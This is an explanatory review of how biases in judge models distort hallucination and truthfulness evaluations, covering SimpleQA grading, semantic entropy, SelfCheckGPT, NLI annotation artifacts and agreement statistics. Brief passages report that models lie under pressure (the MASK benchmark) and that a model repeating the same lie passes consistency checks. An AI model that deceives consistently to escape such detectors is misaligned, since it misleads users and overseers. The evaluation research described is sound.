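# Hidden biases when one AI model judges another's consistency or truthfulness

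## What does it mean for one model to judge whether another is truthful?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent text that is false or unsupported by the material they are working from. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Models produce too much text for people to check by hand, so many tests for hallucination and lying use a second model for part of the checking. The second model is the judge, and the model it assesses is the judged model. Judges also make mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm, but consistent bias can change which model, or which method of catching hallucinations, looks best.

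SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is a simple example of one model judging another's answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had a ChatGPT model compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is marked incorrect because the extra name contradicts the reference, while a reply that tells the user to search the internet is marked not attempted.

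The judge makes mistakes even on this task, which is about as easy as grading gets. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades. In a separate check, a human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 turned out to be right. The researchers assumed that the judge was correct about the 944 answers it accepted, so the check measured false rejections but not false acceptances.

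Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for answers that this judge grades inconsistently. They had it grade each answer ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the answers on which the grades differed most. The difficult cases were correct answers with added detail, near misses (180 stars an hour where the reference has 200) and replies that hedge without quite refusing. Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of questions unattempted and GPT-4o left 1%. A judge that misplaces the line between a hedge and an error would probably penalize one of them far more than the other.

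### Truth, faithfulness, meaning and belief

The World Cup judge had to decide whether an answer was true by checking it against a reference. Other tests measure something else, although reports on them often use the same word, "hallucination," for the results.

A text is faithful if it agrees with a given source, whether or not the source is true. A summary that repeats an article's wrong date is faithful but false, and silently correcting the date would make the summary unfaithful. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for agreement with either a source or the facts, but notes that a judge can check a summary against its source alone, while checking the answer to an open question requires a correct answer from outside. A judge can also be better at one of these tasks than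 the other. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policy from 0 to 2. The judge averaged 1.67 and the people 1.63 on whether the answers rested on the retrieved documents, compared with 1.44 and 1.24 on whether the answers were correct.

Some tests check only whether a model's answers agree in meaning. They ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. Researchers compare the answers using natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and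 "Paris is the capital of France" do. This can fail when correct answers differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". Both answers were correct, but the method flagged them as a likely hallucination because the full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date. The method can also miss errors, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

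A model is honest when it says what it believes, and accurate when its beliefs match the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, then test whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. They found it unreliable to have a judge compare the two replies directly, so their judge extracts the value each reply asserts, such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020, and a program compares the values. In their data, models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that had its judge check truth and called the result honesty would therefore have reported that honesty increased with computing power.

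### Classifiers and prompted models

The judge can be an NLI classifier or a prompted language model. An NLI classifier is a fairly small model trained on many labelled sentence pairs to output entailment, contradiction or neutral. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. Farquhar and colleagues tried both DeBERTa-large, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, which they asked whether one answer semantically entails the other. They chose GPT-3.5, whose verdicts agreed well with human raters. A classifier can do only what it learned from its training examples, including any accidental patterns in them. A prompted model can judge any question someone can write down, such as which of two essays is better, but its general preferences about writing may also affect its verdicts.

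Prompted judging spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers that six chatbots gave to 80 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 voted on the same material. With ties left out, GPT-4 matched the human votes in 85% of cases, while people matched one another in 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. The paper also named three biases that later work has continued to study: position bias (favouring an answer for its place in the order), verbosity bias (favouring the longer answer) and self-enhancement bias (favouring the judge's own answers), though Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to establish the last. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls model judging the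 dominant way of evaluating language models. The five newer judges in that study showed almost no position bias, but four of them strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose.

The 80% figure, however, is about preference. Zheng and colleagues asked which answer was better, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. They acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety and had yet to evaluate honesty, among other qualities. In a small experiment that does bear on truth, they showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and then used it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown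 misled it. A bias found in preference judging is therefore a reason to look for the same bias in truthfulness judging, but its size there has to be measured separately.

### The judge in the detector and the judge behind the labels

A hallucination detector gives each answer a risk score. Farquhar and colleagues use a judge within the detector to sort sampled answers into groups by meaning. The score is the spread of answers over these groups, which they call semantic entropy.

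To test a detector, researchers must also know which answers were wrong, and they often use a judge model again to label them. *DRIFT* (2026) gives GPT-4o the question, the true answer and the model's answer, and uses its verdict of right or wrong as the label. The judge in *CHORD* (2026) first chooses among correct, hallucination and abstention, so that an admission of uncertainty is not counted as a false claim. Using a judge has an advantage over the older method of counting shared words, which penalizes a right answer in unexpected wording. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of labelling answers with human annotations of 450 answers and found that model judges came closest to the human annotations.

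A mistake by the judge inside the detector makes the detector worse, which sound labels will show, but a mistake in the labels distorts the measurement itself. If both judges make the same mistake, the labels hide the detector's error. Suppose the judge behind the labels had also required dates to match to the day. It would have marked the correct BSkyB answer wrong, and the detector's false alarm would have counted as a success. Santilli and colleagues warn of this problem when one model fills both roles, although they expect the effect to be modest as long as the judge's errors are rare.

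### Counting a judge's errors

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports enough data to calculate both for a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers. For every 1,000 answers, people accepted 720, and the judge accepted 612 of those, a sensitivity of 0.85. People rejected the other 280, and the judge rejected 271 of those, a specificity of 0.97. The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted, because it tended to fail answers that were right but short on detail. It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%.

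Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each labels an answer "correct", then kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). In the legal example, p_e is 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379, or about 0.55, and kappa is 0.74. Pairs of human raters in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) averaged 0.80. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calculates that 85% agreement on the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. If 95 answers in 100 are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Kappa can also be low for a good judge when the labels are this lopsided, so *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports other measures of agreement instead.

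Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge's errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. If the legal judge's errors were split evenly between the two, agreement would stay at 88.3% and the estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy would be exactly right, at 72.0%. Yet kappa, the usual measure, would drop slightly to 0.71, making the biased judge look a little better than the unbiased one.

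### Errors that blur and errors that reverse

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how a judge's errors affect a reported score. The share of answers that a judge accepts equals sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy), where sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts and specificity is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. With their example values of 0.9 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the more accurate model still scores higher because the judge has the same error rates for both.

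That condition can easily fail. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge accepts 90% of each model's correct answers, but it catches 90% of A's wrong answers and only 70% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. A then scores 58% and B scores 63%, and a larger test would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Detectors face the same problem. Their usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, and a version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69. A made-up case with five answers shows how AUROC depends on which answers are labeled correct.

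| Answer | Truth | Risk score from detector 1 | Risk score from detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | correct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b | correct | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | correct | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| d | wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e | wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three correct ones gives six pairs. Detector 1 ranks five of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, but wrongly rates c as riskier than d. Detector 2 ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

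If the judge that produces the labels wrongly rejects one correct answer, and the mistake is equally likely to fall on a, b or c, detector 1 averages 0.72 and detector 2 averages 0.83. Both look worse than they are and the gap narrows, but the better detector still scores higher. If the judge always rejects c, detector 1 rises to a perfect 1 and detector 2 falls to 0.67. This could happen if c is long and both the judge and detector 1 penalize long answers.

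Santilli and colleagues prove that label errors independent of a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, while errors correlated with the scores distort the ranking of methods. In their experiments with eight detection methods, four datasets and four models, the ranking changed depending on how the answers were labelled. The shared factor they could identify was answer length. They think others, such as vocabulary or writing style, would be harder to detect.

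## How do consistency checks turn a judge's verdicts into a hallucination score?

A consistency check uses a formula to combine the judge's verdicts on a model's repeated answers into a risk score. It relies on the idea that facts a model has learned will stay the same across its answers, while made-up details will vary. The two best-known checks, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, use different verdicts and formulas, so a judge's mistakes affect their scores differently.

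### SelfCheckGPT: averaging contradictions

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage on each of 238 subjects, mostly people. They then sampled 20 more passages per subject at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random. The method scores each sentence of the original passage separately.

In the version that uses NLI, each sampled passage in turn is the premise and the sentence under test is the hypothesis. The classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, produces a raw score for each of its three classes. The method throws away the score for "neutral" and turns the other two, z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction, into a probability:

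P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The sentence's hallucination score is the average of this probability over the 20 samples. A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. The whole passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

Dropping "neutral" makes the score unreliable when the samples never mention what the sentence is about. Suppose the main passage says that a politician studied chemistry and no sample says anything about education. A good classifier will call every pair neutral, and might give neutral 95%, contradiction 4% and entailment 1%. Without the neutral class, the contradiction probability becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, and the sentence looks like a hallucination. If the leftover 5% had split the other way, the score would have been 0.2. The score therefore depends on the ratio between two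 very small probabilities. Averaging over 20 samples will not fix this if the classifier favors the same class each time, perhaps because of some accidental pattern in its training data. This follows from the formula, and its practical effect would have to be measured.

Other versions treat the same sentence differently. Manakul and colleagues also tried prompting a judge to say whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that no sample mentions should score 1. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, keeps the neutral class in its NLI version, which would give the chemistry sentence 0.04. It also scores a whole answer by its worst sentence instead of the average. The same sentence can therefore score 0.04, 0.8 or 1 under methods all called SelfCheckGPT. It is not obvious which is best, since a detail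 that appears in only one of 21 passages may be invented or simply minor.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 wrote. Manakul and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores about 73 out of 100 on this data. The NLI version scored 92.5 and the prompted version 93.4. The gap between them was wider on the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in passages that were not wholly invented. On that task, the NLI version scored 45.2 and the prompted version 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

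Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86 for the prompted judge and from 0.74 to 0.79 for the NLI classifier. Some of the method's errors therefore come from using the model's own samples as evidence, however good the judge is.

### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

SelfCheckGPT can score each sentence of a long passage. Semantic entropy is better suited to short answers, and it gives one score to the whole set of answers to a question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues later refined it. It has three steps:

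1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten.
2. The judge sorts the answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. The judge compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, and the answer joins a group if the two entail each other. If it matches none, it starts a new group. The judge sees the question along with the answers, because "Paris" on its own does not state anything.
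3. A formula measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If p(c) is the probability of group c, semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

A group's probability can be the total probability that the model assigned to its answers. When only the text is available, researchers can use the group's share of the samples instead, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well. The resulting entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all the answers fall into one group. For ten equally weighted samples, it reaches its maximum of 2.30 when each answer is in its own group.

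In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating the three as different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two because they mean the same thing gives 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

The second step saves work by comparing a new answer with only one member of each group. This would be safe if the judge's verdicts were transitive, so that whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a fallible judge's verdicts may not be, and then the same answers and verdicts can produce different entropies depending on which answer comes first. For example, a judge might match a short answer with a medium one and the medium one with a long one, but not the short one with the long one. If the medium answer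 comes first, the other two join its group and the entropy is 0. If the short answer comes first, the medium one joins its group, but the long one is compared with the short one and starts a second group, so the entropy is 0.64.

Farquhar and colleagues say they "arbitrarily" pick the first member of a group as its representative. Since samples arrive in random order, this probably adds noise more than it favours any kind of answer. Comparing every pair would reveal the conflicts, but ten answers would need 45 comparisons instead of as few as nine, and researchers would still need a rule for resolving the conflicts.

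A looser test of equivalence makes the problem worse. When Farquhar and colleagues checked claims in biographies, they used DeBERTa as the judge. Because DeBERTa misses some true matches, they counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", which avoids the false alarm about BSkyB's launch. But it would also group "1998" with "3 March 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". Even a perfect judge can therefore produce groups that depend on which answer came first.

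### What a wrong split or merger does to the score

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra each time. Seven answers are short, and three are wordier, such as "The city that serves as Australia's national capital is Canberra". If a judge wrongly puts the three wordier answers in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0 to −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats. Seven answers of Canberra and three of Sydney would get the same score.

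A judge that merges answers with different meanings hides real disagreement. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. If each came up five times in ten, the entropy should be 0.69. A judge that overlooked the one-letter difference would make it 0, the same as if all ten answers had agreed.

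| Ten sampled answers | What the judge does | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say Canberra | Groups them correctly | 10 | 0 |
| All say Canberra | Splits off the three wordier answers | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| All say Canberra | Also splits the wordier answers from one another | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 |
| Five G12C, five G12D | Groups them correctly | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| Five G12C, five G12D | Merges the two variants | 10 | 0 |

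Even a fairly accurate judge can make such errors often, because each score depends on many verdicts. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their classifier judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA's trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on CoQA's conversational questions about a passage. If a judge wrongly rejects 7% of matching pairs and its errors are independent, it has a 52% chance of getting all nine comparisons right (0.93 to the ninth power) and putting ten equivalent answers in one group. It would split the other 48% of such sets. Real errors are unlikely to be independent and probably cluster on questions whose answers vary in wording or detail, which would leave most sets intact and damage some badly.

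The difference between right and wrong answers can be small compared with these errors. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.27 groups when the model's answer was correct and 1.77 when it was wrong. A single false split adds a whole group, which is twice that difference. On TriviaQA the averages were 1.89 and 3.89, so one false split would matter less.

As with label errors, the greater danger is a judge that is stricter with some kinds of answer than others. It might well be stricter with long answers, since they contain more details that can differ.

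### Errors that even a perfect judge would miss

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both measure only agreement between samples, so they can miss a false statement even when the judge makes no mistakes. If a model repeats a popular misconception in all ten samples, the judge will put the samples in one group, and semantic entropy will be 0. SelfCheckGPT will also give a low hallucination score, because every sample entails the false statement.

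A model that tells the same lie every time will look as consistent as one that tells the truth. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against deception.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share where all ten had the same meaning must be at least as high, since a model can also repeat a false claim in different words.

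The 12% figure limits how much a better judge could help. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a correct one, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If 12% of wrong answers have zero entropy, AUROC cannot exceed 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94. Semantic entropy scored 0.705 for this model and dataset, which is 0.295 short of a perfect score. Identical repeats can account for at most 0.12 of that shortfall. The rest must have other causes, possibly including false claims repeated in new words, correct answers that vary, and errors by the judge.

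Since a better judge cannot catch repeated errors, Li and colleagues changed the model under test. They trained it on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, then trained it further to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. They hoped it would then give more conflicting answers when it was wrong. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama-3 rose from 0.778 to 0.810, compared with 0.775 after ordinary fine-tuning. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, it rose from 0.676 to 0.752, but ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.745. Training for variety therefore seems to help in some cases and add little in others. It also gives the judge more paraphrases to recognize, and so more chances to mistake rewordings of one correct answer for different answers.

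A related problem arises within a single long answer, where one false claim can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also more of these later claims (10,900) than first claims (2,858).

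Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model is uncertain when it first goes wrong, but then treats its false statement as settled and continues fluently. If a model has just invented a university for someone, it may be consistent about what that person studied there. This failure differs from giving the same false answer in ten separate samples, though the detector measures too little disagreement in both cases. The comparison covers only false claims, so it shows that later ones look safer than the first, but not how often they look as safe as true claims.

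### How well the checks work in 2026 benchmarks

OpenHalDet tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summarization, mathematics, science, code, tool use and other tasks. Four small open models each gave one main answer and five further sampled answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the main answers as correct, hallucinated or abstaining. The benchmark excluded abstentions from the scores. The table shows the average AUROC over all the datasets for the two consistency checks and for perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer.

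| Model giving the answers | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT with NLI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Perplexity needs no judge or extra samples, yet it beat semantic entropy on all four models and SelfCheckGPT on three. In a timing test with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples, while semantic entropy took 444, most of it spent generating samples. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, however, perplexity requires access to the model's word probabilities.

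The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored between 0.71 and 0.79 and SelfCheckGPT between 0.83 and 0.92. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance. A likely reason is that the models wrote out their working. Two correct solutions that take different steps do not entail each other, so a strict judge will treat them as different answers even when they reach the same number.

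TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so models should often repeat the same error when answering them. Semantic entropy scored 0.54 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, worse than on TriviaQA for all four models. That would fit models often repeating the same popular falsehood, but the benchmark did not count repeats, and the test set had only about 150 questions. The larger Llama-3.3-70B showed the same weakness, with semantic entropy scoring 0.57 on TruthfulQA and 0.70 on TriviaQA.

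Even these modest figures may be slightly too high. The benchmark uses the test data to set the direction of each detector's score, so a detector that ranks answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.45 is reported at 0.55. No reported result can fall below 0.5, and on small datasets a detector that guesses at random will tend to score above it. The versions tested also differ from the originals. Semantic entropy used five samples instead of ten, and its judge was RoBERTa instead of GPT-3.5.

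*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found similarly weak results with another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It used 7,617 questions from seven datasets: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, SQuAD 2.0, PopQA, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and BoolQ. Semantic entropy with an NLI judge reached an AUROC of 0.595 on its own, and simplified versions of SelfCheckGPT reached about 0.58. A classifier trained on 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.81.

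The AUROC of 0.81 probably overstates how well the combination separates true answers from false ones. The share of answers labelled as hallucinations ranged from 27% on BoolQ to 85% on MuSiQue, so a classifier could do well on the pooled data partly by recognizing which dataset a question came from. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested on each dataset separately, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, although the smaller training sets may explain some of the drop.

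The labels in this study are also rough. An answer counted as correct if its embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, had a similarity above 0.85 to the reference answer's embedding. A correct but wordy answer could score below 0.85, and an answer with one wrong digit could score above it. The low score for semantic entropy therefore reflects both the detector's errors and errors in the labels.

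The full 31-signal classifier reached only 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, one of the weakest results. This dataset includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Bera and colleagues attribute the low score to Mistral consistently making up an answer instead of declining to give one, which leaves little disagreement for the signals to detect.

These results are well below the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024, but the judge is not the only difference between the studies. Their tests covered short factual questions and simple mathematics problems, with ten samples per question and labels from GPT-4. On TriviaQA, a dataset both studies used, OpenHalDet still reported scores of 0.71 to 0.79, so much of the drop in its average comes from the wider range of tasks. Measuring the judge's share of the drop would require running different judges on the same sampled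 answers and scoring them against the same human labels.

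## Which shortcuts do entailment models take, and do they distort faithfulness scores?

SNLI and MultiNLI, the two best-known datasets for training NLI classifiers, contain annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people wrote the sentence pairs that let a model guess the label without doing the task. A classifier that has learned these patterns can score well on the usual tests but perform badly on other kinds of text, such as summaries or chatbot answers.

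### Guessing the label without the premise

Researchers built SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs, by showing crowd workers an image caption and asking for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely not true. The caption became the premise, and each new sentence became a hypothesis labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. MultiNLI used the same method but took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

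*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines the sentences workers wrote. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence made this vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one gave her a motive (providing for her family), and the contradiction added the word "not". Similar patterns appear throughout the dataset. "Animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, "sad" and "tall" to neutral, and "nobody" and "cat" to contradiction, "cat" probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Length is also a clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into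 "animals outdoors".

To test how well these clues alone predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets, six of which appear here.

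| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Accuracy without the premise | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
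| MPE | Simplified image captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

A network that never saw the premises did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains came on datasets where people were asked to write the hypotheses, but automatically generated hypotheses can also contain clues to the label. On SPR, where the hypotheses were generated automatically, the network beat the best published result of 80.6%.

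A high score on this test shows that a shortcut exists, but a classifier that sees both texts may not use it. So Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. But part of the gap could exist because items without the usual clues are also harder to judge by their meaning.

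A cleaner test keeps the hypothesis fixed and changes only the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first repeated the older experiment with ELECTRA-Small, a compact classifier, which scored 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it. Román Jaimes then picked items whose hypotheses contained phrases that strongly hint at the label, and had a language model edit each premise just enough to change the right label. For example, "The boys are outside" follows from the original premise about two boys on a trampoline, but not from the edited premise, which puts the trampoline inside.

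The classifier got 81.6% of the 936 items in this test right, half of them original and half edited, but it got both members right in only 63.5% of the 468 pairs. That implies about 172 wrong answers across about 171 pairs, so the classifier almost never got both members of a pair wrong. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so in about 16 pairs. This pattern is what we would expect if the classifier often gives the same label when the premise changes. Because the test uses items chosen for their giveaway phrases, it overstates how often this would happen on ordinary SNLI items.

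### Mistaking shared words for shared meaning

With other shortcuts, a model uses both texts but gives too little weight to how the words fit together. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", yet every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and so would accept such pairs.

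Training on MultiNLI can teach a classifier this rule, because the rule is right for 89% of the training items it applies to. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 items that support it and 261 that contradict it. They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rule is right only half the time. Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, did almost perfectly on the pairs where the rule gives the right answer. On the other pairs, most of their scores were below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped who did what to whom.

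A summary that reverses the buyer and the seller in a takeover makes the same kind of error, and a judge that follows the overlap rule would pass it. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe, which suggests that better data could have improved the classifiers. The models they tested date from 2018 or earlier, and a newer classifier such as DeBERTa may fail much less often.

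### Counterparts in large language models

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, then trained classifiers on the hypotheses the models wrote. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label for 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% of Llama's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions.

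The models' hypotheses also shared artifacts with human-written ones. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on new human-written ones. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the models' output, so careful selection might remove some of the artifacts. But developers now train some specialized judges on synthetic data, and an NLI classifier could learn artifacts from a language model's output just as older ones learned them from crowd workers' writing.

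A prompted judge may never have been trained on SNLI, but its training text contains many facts about the world. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether this leads models to accept a familiar statement regardless of the premise. They took pairs such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true but no longer follows from the premise. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown.

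LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to say that a randomly altered premise entailed a hypothesis when they had called the hypothesis true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. A manual check found that about 10% of the altered premises did entail the hypothesis, so some of these answers were correct. Telling the models to ignore what they already knew made little difference.

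They found a second bias, toward accepting inferences from rarer phrases to more common ones. Specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements often entail general ones. For example, if whiskey "consists chiefly of" alcohol, then it "contains" alcohol. A model can use this as a shortcut by answering "entailment" whenever the premise has the rarer phrase. When they replaced names with placeholders so that the three models could not recognize the facts, the models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the premise had the rarer phrase than if it had the more common one.

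These biases can make a model look much more capable than it is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where relying on familiarity gave the right answer and 10.8 on items where it gave the wrong one. Placeholders narrowed the gap, to 67.1 and 18.8, but also removed information that had helped on the first group. The main experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and a smaller analysis found similar errors in GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to how large the biases are now, though they are still a reason to test a judge for them.

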